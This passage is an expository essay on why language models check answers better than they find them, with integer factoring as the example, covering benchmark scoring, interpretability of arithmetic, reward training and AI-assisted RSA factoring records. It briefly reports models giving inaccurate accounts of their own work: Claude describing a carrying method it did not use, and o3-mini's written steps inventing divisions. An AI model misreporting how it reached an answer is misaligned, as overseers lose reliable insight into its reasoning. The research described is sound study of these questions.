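GPT-4's false factorisations from 2023, such as 13 × 745 for 9,677, look like an unfinished version of the fourth procedure. Their products are about the right size but have the wrong last digit. A model that guesses like this and skips the multiplication will show a gap on numbers of any length, however easy they are to factor.

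### Measuring the gap fairly

A model that guesses scores 50 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no check and almost nothing on finding factors. Subtracting one raw score from the other would therefore show a large gap for a model with no ability at either task. The correction for guessing by Davidson and colleagues prevents this. If a share α of the proposals is wrong, and the model accepts correct proposals at a rate a and rejects wrong ones at a rate r, the raw and corrected checking scores are

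$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,r, \qquad U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha).$$

If half of the proposals are wrong, a perfect checker gets a corrected score of 0.5, while a perfect finder scores 1. Doubling the checker's corrected score puts both on the same scale, and the result simplifies to a + r − 1. A model that always answers no has a = 0 and r = 1, so it scores 0.

The correction nearly halves the gap in their own results. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right half of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80 per cent of correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones, an average of 84 per cent. The raw gap is therefore 34 percentage points. On the doubled scale the checking score is 68 per cent, so the corrected gap is 18 points.

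Guessing sometimes works for finding factors too, which matters for short numbers. A model that picks at random from the 24 primes below the square root of 8,633 is right 4 per cent of the time. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) documents how success from guessing can look like ability. In its proof-planning puzzles, a model chooses among B branches, only one of which leads to the proof. As the puzzles got harder, accuracy with two or four branches stayed at about 1/B, the rate expected from guessing, rather than falling to zero.

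The wrong proposals have to pass the usual shortcut checks. For 178,097 (313 × 569), a suitable wrong proposal is 277 × 641. Its product, 177,557, is only 0.3 per cent too small, ends in 7 and has the same digit sum, 32. A model that also tests remainders after division by 7 or 11 would still catch it. Longer numbers give the experimenter enough primes to match those remainders too.

A model can also reject some wrong proposals without considering the number being factorised. If the experimenter makes them by changing a digit, 97 may become 95 or 87, which a model can reject because they aren't prime. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured this problem in ordinary benchmarks by training a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It was right 83 per cent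 of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10 per cent.

The same test would work for factoring. The experimenter could train a classifier on the proposed factors without showing it the number to be factored, and any accuracy above 50 per cent would reveal a flaw in the set of proposals. Each proposal should also appear on its own, because a model that sees several at once can pick the odd one out, which is easier than deciding whether 313 × 569 equals 178,097.

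### A gap from partial memory

Only two of the three kinds of gap that Davidson and colleagues distinguish, the factual and the computational, can arise in factoring. A gap on 2,047 may be factual, a gap on 8,633 could be either, and a gap on a random twenty-digit semiprime is almost certainly computational.

Their main experiment shows how a gap between supplying facts and judging them develops. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the training text, they asked the models to supply the answers and, separately, to judge whether given answers were correct. Judging improved first in every model. For a while, models could judge answers well above chance but supply almost none of them. With more training, the gap usually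 closed.

The gap could also reopen when the researchers trained the models further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original answers fell sharply, while their ability to recognise those answers declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

Training text also contains factorisations of small numbers, in tables, exercises and worked examples. The equation 8,633 = 89 × 97 may appear often enough for a model to rate it as more plausible than 8,633 = 79 × 107, but not often enough for the model to produce the factors when asked. Such a model would fail to find the factors but correctly check a proposed factorisation, without doing any arithmetic. Its scores would look the same as those of a model that can multiply but can't search for factors. A gap on small semiprimes may therefore come from partial memory, even though factoring is much harder than multiplying for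 long numbers.

Comparing 2,047 with 1,909 is one way to detect this, and changing how much the model reasons is another. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not meaningfully help GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 3 produce facts such as basketball scores, which is unsurprising because such facts can't be calculated. The factors of 8,633 can be, so if extra reasoning greatly raises a model's success at finding factors, the missing part was probably calculation rather than memory. This would be weaker evidence of how the model answered before it had room to reason, because it may have switched from recall to division.

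### The objection from retrieval

Researchers often explain a gap between finding and checking with complexity theory, in which checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) object that this argument should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they perform "approximate retrieval". Complexity theory compares the best algorithm for finding an answer with the best algorithm for checking one, and a model that produces the most likely text given its training runs neither. Whether "yes" or "no" is likelier after a question about 89 × 97 depends on the text the model has seen, not on the number of digit products in the multiplication.

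The researchers tested GPT-4 on several problems, including the game of 24 and graph colouring. In graph colouring, the model must give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a colouring is an NP-complete problem, while checking one only requires looking at each connection. GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again using its own feedback, for up to 15 rounds. They also tested its checking separately, with and without written steps.

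| Task and type of check | Solved at first attempt | Solved with self-checking | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Corrected checking score (a + r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, direct | 5% | 3% | 79.3% | 89.6% | 68.9% |
| Game of 24, step by step | 5% | 32% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Graph colouring, direct | 16% | 2% | 4.2% | 93.5% | −2.3% |
| Graph colouring, step by step | 16% | 0% | 39.8% | 89.3% | 29.1% |

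The colouring results support the objection and show that a check that is trivial for a short program can be beyond a particular model. GPT-4's direct verdicts were right 72.4 per cent of the time, less than the 76.4 per cent it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. An earlier study of the same problem, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), found that GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings. In the self-checking runs, it produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 networks but recognised none of them. In 39 of those cases, it claimed a conflict between points that were either not connected or not the same colour.

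In the game of 24, GPT-4 was much better at checking than at finding, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers tested finding on 100 of the harder problems and checking on 1,000 problems of all levels. Self-checking without written steps still didn't help, and the published counts suggest that this was because GPT-4 accepted too many of its own wrong expressions. It accepted about 35 per cent of them (25 of 71), compared with about 10 per cent of the wrong expressions that the researchers had made by altering correct ones or choosing at random (295 of 3,000). If 5 answers in 100 are right, a checker like this accepts about four right answers and 33 wrong ones.

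A model may easily reject a random pair of factors and still accept the false factorisations it tends to produce, so a factoring test should include some of those false factorisations. They can't replace the matched proposals, because each model makes different mistakes, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to recognise.

The best reply to the objection is in the appendix to the 2024 paper. When GPT-4 wrote out its check step by step, it judged 98.8 per cent of the expressions correctly, and self-checking raised its success in the game from 5 to 32 per cent. The written checks took 17 times as many tokens. GPT-4 could hardly have memorised the answers for thousands of randomly altered expressions, so it must have worked out most of them.

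A model that recalls small facts in the right order is carrying out an algorithm, as a person does when multiplying 89 by 97 on paper. A defender of the retrieval account could argue that GPT-4 evaluated (11 − 7) × (9 − 1) this way, by recalling that 11 − 7 is 4, that 9 − 1 is 8 and that 4 × 8 is 32. But the number of steps would still matter. Trial division on a long semiprime needs more steps than the model can write, whether it retrieves each remainder or computes it.

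The objection is therefore right about short numbers and immediate answers, where complexity theory predicts nothing about a model's scores. It is much weaker for models that write out their steps. Even then, complexity theory gives only how many steps a procedure needs. It doesn't predict whether a model will carry them out correctly, as the colouring results with written steps show.

### Checking without being able to find

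Retrieval also doesn't easily explain an experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. Finding one is NP-complete. The model had to score a true cycle above a false one, so guessing would be right half the time.

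One version of the model scored a proposed route by comparing the probability it assigned to the route's text after training with the probability before training. On networks it had not seen in training, it ranked 99.3 per cent of the pairs correctly but generated no correct cycles.

Razin and colleagues also proved that such a combination is possible in general. To be a good checker, the model only has to raise the probability of correct answers by a fixed factor during training. Suppose a model gives the right factors of a long semiprime a probability of one in a billion, and training raises this to one in a hundred million. The tenfold rise marks the factors as correct, but the model will still almost never write them. A single network can therefore have a computational gap between finding factors and checking them without failing to use any ability it has.

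### When checking is part of finding

Reasoning models check their work as they go, so finding an answer and checking it are not fully separate tasks. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts an average of 19.1 checks of recent steps and 6.1 checks of the whole answer per chain of thought. Corrected steps were more likely to be right than the originals, and the final answer was much more likely to build on them. Checks of the whole answer mostly end by restating it.

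*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for revisions. In four reasoning models, over 90 per cent of revisions left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong, and only a small fraction turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second result is better evidence of how well the models checked their work, because the first could also come from a model that is usually right the first time and has little to correct.

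These findings suggest that a model using trial division gains most by checking each remainder as soon as it writes it. This improves its score at finding factors, so the gap should narrow for numbers where the model can finish the search within the output limit. The gap should remain for longer numbers.

### What scores can settle

An experimenter who chooses the numbers well can use a model's scores to rule out some procedures. A model that factors 887,597 as reliably as 8,633 is not guessing downwards from the square root. One that does equally well on numbers with smallest factors of 3, 23 and 89 is not relying on the simple digit tests. If a model factors famous numbers much more often than equally hard obscure ones, it is probably recalling some of the answers.

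Such comparisons need about 400 numbers of each kind to distinguish a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 60 per cent with reasonable confidence, and there are far fewer than 400 famous small semiprimes. For a model with public training data, it would be better to count how often each factorisation appears in the data and see whether accuracy rises with that count.

A perfect score is the least informative about which procedure a model uses. A model that factors every four-digit semiprime could be recalling the factors, dividing by each prime in turn, testing all the small primes in parallel, or starting from the square root and working down. Mixtures of procedures are also hard to identify. A model that remembers the factors of half the numbers and divides carefully for the rest may have the same average score as one that always divides and often makes mistakes.

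The length of the written reasoning is some evidence of which procedure a model used. A model using trial division should write a much longer reply for 8,633 than for 8,637, so replies of the same length would count against trial division. But the written steps may omit or invent divisions, as o3-mini's did when it claimed to have followed a program by hand.

### Inside the models

Some researchers have directly studied how models do arithmetic, though mostly addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four open models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They used numbers and answers small enough to fit in one token, which meant up to 1,000 for their main model, Llama 3 8B. The models had to answer immediately. The researchers replaced parts of each model's internal activity with activity from a different question and noted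 which replacements changed the answer.

When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where neurons in the later layers build the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to give correct answers, and they could match 91 per cent of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number falls within a certain range or leaves a certain remainder on division. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total score. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

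In a made-up example, a few such rules can identify the product of 13 and 67. If one rule places the product between 850 and 899, another gives its last digit as 1, and a third gives its remainder after division by 9 as 7, only 871 fits. People use the same three kinds of test to check a multiplication. With enough of these shortcuts, the distinction between using them and multiplying largely disappears, since together they produce the answer.

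To test whether the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on questions that fit the type, and by less on other questions. Llama had slightly more matching neurons on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right, but together they gave the right answer less support, so the models' mistakes didn't come from a lack of matching rules.

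The study has two limits that matter for factoring. The researchers defined the patterns themselves, so they may have missed others. They also chose models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and they note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

Other studies describe the number representations behind such rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models store each number as a point on a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions around circles. One circle, for example, repeats every ten numbers and so records the last digit. The models add two numbers by combining their positions, and the same representation affects their answers to multiplication, whole-number division and remainder problems. The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses this kind of mechanism for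 dates. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 and converts 14 to February in one forward pass.

These methods can fail where carrying gets complicated. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models predict carries by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, which raises the tens from 9 to 10, so 1 carries into the hundreds and the answer starts with 4. A model that looks only at the tens, which add up to 9 on their own, can miss this carry and start the answer with 3. Looking one digit ahead works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails when there are more. A model that adds this way would therefore be likely to make errors in the middle columns of a long multiplication.

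The transformer design doesn't force a model to work like this. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) examines transformers trained on addition and subtraction and finds circuits that serve both operations as parts of one algorithm. The small multiplication network that Bai and colleagues examined also computed and stored the digit products it needed. A network's method seems to depend largely on its training.

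Checking can be harder than computing. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with single-digit sums and solutions that sometimes contained mistakes. All four models could compute every sum correctly. They could often spot a mistake that made a solution contradict itself, such as stating that 5 + 8 = 13 and then that Jane had 16 apples. If the solution also stated that 5 + 8 = 16, they usually accepted it. Given pairs of one such consistently wrong solution and one correct solution, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged both correctly only 12.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

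The cause was the order of the layers. Attention heads in the middle layers compared the two stated results digit by digit, but the correct sum became available only in later layers, too late to be used in the comparison. When the researchers copied information from layer 22 back to layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on consistent mistakes rose by around 81 percentage points.

A model could accept a false factorisation in the same way. If a reply states that 8,633 = 89 × 107 and then names 89 and 107 as the factors, the two statements are consistent, and a model that only compares them would accept the answer. A fair test should present each proposed product once, without explanation. However, these were small models that answered immediately, and a model that writes out its check can compute the product before it gives a verdict.

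Asking a model how it reached an answer does not settle which procedure it used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum, while another uses a learned rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from the method it uses.

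A short search found no study that traces how a general language model tests divisibility or factors a number. Researchers could use the methods already applied to addition. If a model immediately gives 89 as a factor of 8,633, they could look for an internal signal that 89 leaves no remainder, then switch it off and see whether the answer changes. If the signal also appears for numbers too obscure to have been memorised, the model is testing divisors. If the answer stays the same without the signal, the model found 89 some other way.

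## What can be gained from cheap, exact checking?

A program can check a model's factorisation of 8,633 with one multiplication, whatever procedure the model used. With that check, a developer can pick the correct answer out of many attempts, reward a model for correct answers during training, or confirm the output of a program that the model wrote.

### Many attempts, one correct answer

Suppose that a model factors a number with probability p at each attempt and that the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

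$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. An exact checker can then find it by multiplying each proposed pair of factors. Without a checker, the correct answer would be hard to spot, because it would appear only about three times and a common mistake could appear more often.

When the chance p of success on each attempt is small, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a factor, and p can fall exponentially as the number being factored gets longer. The table describes a model that uses only the length of the two factors and outputs a random prime of that length. Either factor counts as a success, because division gives the other.

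| Digits in each factor | Primes of that length | Chance per guess | Guesses for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 3 | 143 | 1.4% | 213 |
| 4 | 1,061 | 0.19% | 1,588 |
| 5 | 8,363 | 0.024% | about 12,500 |
| 6 | 68,906 | 0.0029% | about 103,000 |
| 10 | 404 million | 0.0000005% | about 605 million |

A model with a better method would start with a higher p, the probability that a single sample gives the correct factors. But if p still falls by a constant factor with each added digit, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of digits.

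Checking unfinished answers would greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, consider a model that writes D random bits when only one string is correct. Generating whole strings until one passes takes 2^D × D calls to the model on average, with one call per bit. If a perfect checker can tell after each bit whether the bits so far begin the correct string, 2D calls are enough. For 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

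Multiplication can't check factors bit by bit. The first four bits of 89 are 1011, and checking whether 8,633 has a seven-bit factor that begins that way means deciding whether it has a factor between 88 and 95. That is the decision version of factoring, so anyone with a fast, perfect checker of partial answers could factor quickly. Starting from the last digit doesn't help either, because a factor ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 can always be paired with a number ending in 3, 1, 9 or 7 respectively to give a product ending in 3.

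Botta and colleagues also prove that an answer can be easy to check but hard to produce, even for a model with very simple output probabilities. They use the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. A proposed choice is quick to check by addition, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The sampling formula also assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every number. A model that solves 1 per cent of test numbers at the first attempt might have a 1 per cent chance on each, or it might always solve the same 1 per cent and never the others. In the second case, 300 attempts per number would solve no more than one attempt does. Google DeepMind's diffusion network factored 8.3 per cent of numbers with 20 factor bits, with one attempt at each. If it had the same chance on every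 number, 35 attempts at each, checked by multiplication, would raise the figure to 95 per cent, but one attempt per number isn't enough to tell whether the chances were equal. O3-mini almost always missed the factor 1,861 of 6,340,427, so repeated attempts would probably help it little there.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose that the checker accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

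$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\,f}.$$

| Wrong answers accepted (f) | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 24 | 73% | 20% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more sampling produces more accepted answers without changing the proportion that are wrong. The first row describes the last-digit and remainder tests, which accept about one in 24 random wrong products. If the model factors a number correctly 1 per cent of the time, four out of five factorisations that pass these tests would be false, although the same tests classify 98 per cent of proposals correctly when half of the proposals are correct. A checker that is good enough for easy numbers can therefore be too unreliable for hard ones. Exact multiplication avoids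 this problem because its f is zero.

Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 multiplied correctly about one time in seven. A check that relied on its multiplication would need about seven times as many attempts as an exact check, provided that GPT-5's errors varied from one attempt to the next.

### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning uses the same check to change the model itself. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 sources of such problems, which they call verifiable environments. Each has a question template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that scores the answers.

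An environment for factoring would be simple to build. The generator picks two primes of a given length and multiplies them, and a template turns the product into a factoring question. The scoring program multiplies the two factors in the reply and gives a reward of 1 if both are above 1 and their product matches, and 0 otherwise. Without the first condition, a model could earn the reward by answering 1 × 8,633. Reasoning Gym's factorisation task also pairs a generator with a checker.

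Neither program has to factor anything, because the generator starts from the answer. Zeng and colleagues do the same with Sudoku, by blanking out cells in a completed grid, and with integrals, by differentiating a function and asking the model to recover the original. They don't let the model run code in these environments, although code would be quicker and more reliable, because they want it to develop reasoning that carries over to other problems. They compare this to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand when calculators exist.

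The training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt gets the same reward. With G independent attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G.$$

With 16 attempts per problem, nearly every problem is useful if the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and about one in seven is useful if the chance is 1 per cent. If the model is guessing random six-digit primes, only about one problem in 2,150 is useful. If the chance is zero, training gives no signal however long it runs. Near misses don't help, because 89 × 107 scores zero, just as 2 × 3 does. Problems that the model always solves give no signal either. The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues use discards problems that the model always fails or always solves and generates replacements, which takes computing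 time.

RLVE therefore starts with the easiest problems and makes them harder as the model improves. It adds a new level once the model has made enough attempts at the current hardest level and got at least 90 per cent right. When the range of levels becomes too wide, it drops the easiest. A factoring environment could begin with numbers such as 15 and 21 and lengthen the primes by one bit at each level. A model that factors nearly all numbers at one level will usually factor some at the next, which gives it successes to learn from.

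Zeng and colleagues require that anyone who can solve the problems at one level can also solve those at the levels below it. Factoring in general meets this condition, because someone who can factor only four-digit numbers can still factor 15 by multiplying it by the prime 101 and factoring 1,515 into 3 × 5 × 101. An environment limited to semiprimes does not strictly meet it, because 1,515 has three prime factors.

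In the experiments, rising difficulty kept a larger share of problems useful than any fixed range did. It also led to higher accuracy on both the training environment and 50 held-out environments. Training on all 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and logic, so these averages are not evidence of how well such training would teach factoring.

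Training on progressively longer numbers can't stop the search from growing exponentially with length. Beyond some length, trial division no longer fits in a reply. To improve further, the model then needs a faster method such as Pollard's rho, and the reward can reinforce that method only if the model sometimes uses it successfully.

A reward based only on the final factors can also penalise good work. The small DeepSeek model that searched for the factors of 177,750 found them all but left a 3 out of its final list. With this reward it would have scored zero, and training would have discouraged the search as well as the omission.

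### Factoring with code

A model that can run a program doesn't need this training to factor numbers of moderate length. Writing out trial division could take it up to 9.1 billion tokens for a twenty-digit semiprime, whereas calling a standard factoring routine takes one line of code. In Stamm-Wilbrandt's *RSA_numbers*, the free program msieve, running on a desktop processor, factored a 59-digit number in one second, a 79-digit number in 70 seconds and the 100-digit RSA-100 in about 93 minutes. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a quadratic sieve for graphics processors, which carry out thousands of similar calculations at once, factors RSA-100 in 51 seconds on a single data-centre chip.

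For numbers of this size, the model only has to choose the routine, pass it the number and copy the factors into its reply. For much longer numbers, a single call is not enough, because someone has to adapt the software to the hardware, tune its settings and manage many machines. Lawrence, in *quadratic sieve*, describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a GPU version of that method. Codex wrote code very well and could do every step of the accompanying calculation, but Lawrence could not get it to do the full analysis "with any degree of autonomy".

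### RSA-260 and RSA-896

In 1991 the company RSA published a list of semiprimes and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The prizes ended long ago, but people still use the numbers to measure progress. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, explains that the names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. For example, RSA-260 has 260 digits (862 bits), while RSA-896 has 896 bits (270 digits).

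The record before September 2026 was RSA-250, which researchers factored in 2020 with CADO-NFS, a free program for the number field sieve. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, puts the work at roughly 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. Two engineers at AI companies then broke the record within 16 days of each other.

| Number | Length | Completed | Computing used | Elapsed time |
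|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | about 2,700 core-years | a few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | about 13 GPU-years | about two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | ten days |

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factorisation of RSA-260 by posting one 130-digit factor online. Lu joked about having used pencil and paper, and the first press reports were based on little else. In *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?*, published the next day, Hall supposed that Lu had tried random primes and had apparently not used AI. Trying random primes could not have worked, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

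Lu published a technical account six days after the announcement. According to kjfriedo's summary of it on the Czech site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, with the most demanding parts moved to GPUs. Sieving took 3,813 of about 4,900 GPU-days and produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, which are records of smooth numbers. Combining these into squares meant solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows. Lu estimated a cost of about $414,000 and a roughly tenfold saving on sieving compared with the best publicly known work.

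Cognition's AI coding agent, Devin, helped Lu write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. The mathematics was decades old, and Lu stressed that the result was not a new attack on RSA.

Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors but not the method. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that these machines were otherwise idle. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) instead describes Claude's role as coordinating computing capacity. Claude may well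 have done both, and neither account credits it with a new algorithm.

The amount of computing used is also consistent with the same method and slightly better engineering or faster chips. Without its o(1) term, the running-time formula for the number field sieve predicts that RSA-896 needs about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the actual ratio was about 2.2. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks such records, likewise attributes the 2026 results to "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896. At the same efficiency, that would take about a trillion GPU-years.

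Anyone can check the result by multiplying the published factors, without trusting Weis, Claude or the GPU code. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. The full check takes 18,225 digit products, which a computer does in an instant. A bug in the AI-written code could have wasted the whole ten days, but it could not have produced a false factorisation that passed this check.

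Claude could not have done the computation in its own text. Trial division would involve about 2 × 10^132 primes below the square root of RSA-896, and the sieve is just as infeasible for a model writing out each step. Even multiplying the two factors by the schoolbook method would take about 365,000 tokens at 20 per digit product, nearly three times the output limit of 128,000. A model can therefore organise a factorisation that it could neither carry out nor fully check by writing out the steps in a single reply. The record required programming and managing machines, so it is no evidence of how well Claude would factor a ten-digit number unaided, and a poor score on that task would not have ruled out the record.

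In November 2026, AI agents contributed to the attack itself. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found a more efficient way to factor keys of that length, which some older systems still use, and reduced the work needed to forge signatures made with them. By the ordinary sieve formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years at Weis's efficiency. As of 1 December, RSA-896 was still the longest number in the public factoring record.

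## Does the lesson of factoring hold for other tasks?

People who argue that unreliable AI can still be useful often use factoring as an example. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses it to argue that an AI's mistakes matter less when answers are much easier to check than to find. How far this argument applies to other tasks depends on how much they have in common with factoring.

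Factoring a semiprime has four features that few other tasks combine. There is only one correct factorisation, so no one has to decide whether an unexpected answer is also acceptable. The factors are their own certificate, evidence that lets someone else confirm the answer without repeating the search. The check is a multiplication, which requires no judgement. A near miss gets no partial credit.

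| Task | One correct answer? | Short certificate? | Exact check without judgement? | Partial credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a semiprime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding a counterexample to a conjecture | No | Often | Often | No |
| Proving a stated theorem in Lean | No | Not always | Yes | No |
| Proving a theorem in ordinary prose | No | Not always | No | Yes |
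| Writing secure software | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Writing an essay | No | No | No | Yes |

A recent mathematical discovery resembles factoring in that the result can be checked by direct calculation. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant calculated from such a map is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. *Verification Is the Real Capability* (2026) describes a counterexample in three variables that Anthropic's model Fable helped to find. The counterexample fits in one tweet, and two calculations confirm it. One shows that the determinant is a non-zero constant, and the other shows that different inputs give the same output, so no map can undo this one.

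### Judging proofs step by step

Proofs in ordinary prose have no exact check, so researchers have tried using models as judges. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked without tools to solve 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier wrong step, and they marked 58 per cent of the steps as right.

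The researchers then had 29 models judge the solutions. For each model, they published two different averages of its success rates on right steps and on wrong steps, so we can work out the two rates.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Corrected checking score (a + r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 41% |
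| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 12% |

The weaker judges approved almost everything. One open model accepted a step that claimed a general result but proved it for only one input. A model can check a factorisation without being able to find the factors, but Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging such proofs may require some ability to solve the problems. They noticed that the better judges tended to be the better solvers.

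The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own work. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it is weak evidence. A model that approved every step would be right about only the steps it had solved correctly, so its two scores would be equal. If it instead rejected a single incorrect step and approved the rest, it would score higher at verifying than at solving.

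Complete solutions give a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. When it judged complete solutions by all three models, it accepted about 98 per cent of the correct ones and rejected about 59 per cent of the flawed ones, a score of 56 per cent after correcting for guessing. It was therefore much better at judging solutions than at writing them. But if it judged its own 72 solutions at these rates, it would accept about 28 flawed ones along with the 4 correct ones, whereas an exact checker would accept only the correct ones.

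More reasoning made the judges better. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgements from one of the smaller models barely helped, which suggests that its mistakes were too similar to cancel out.

### Supplying the key idea

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, studied a related gap, between finding the idea behind a solution and using it. They chose 182 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and prepared a "primitive" for each, a short observation about why the problem can be solved. It might identify a quantity that never changes or a simpler way to restate the question, but it is not a calculation, general advice or a full proof. A similar hint for 8,633 would be that its factors are close together, which suggests Fermat's method without revealing either factor.

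With these hints, GPT-5.4 solved 158 problems instead of 122, raising its accuracy from 67.03 to 86.81 per cent. The other 11 models gained between 18 and 30 percentage points. However, GPT-5.4 drafted the hints from the answers and worked solutions, and three human experts then reviewed them. Some hints may therefore have helped by giving away part of the answer. Xing and colleagues tested other kinds of help on three of the models.

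| Help given | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 45% | 53% |
| The model's own attempt at the key idea | 49% | 46% | 41% |
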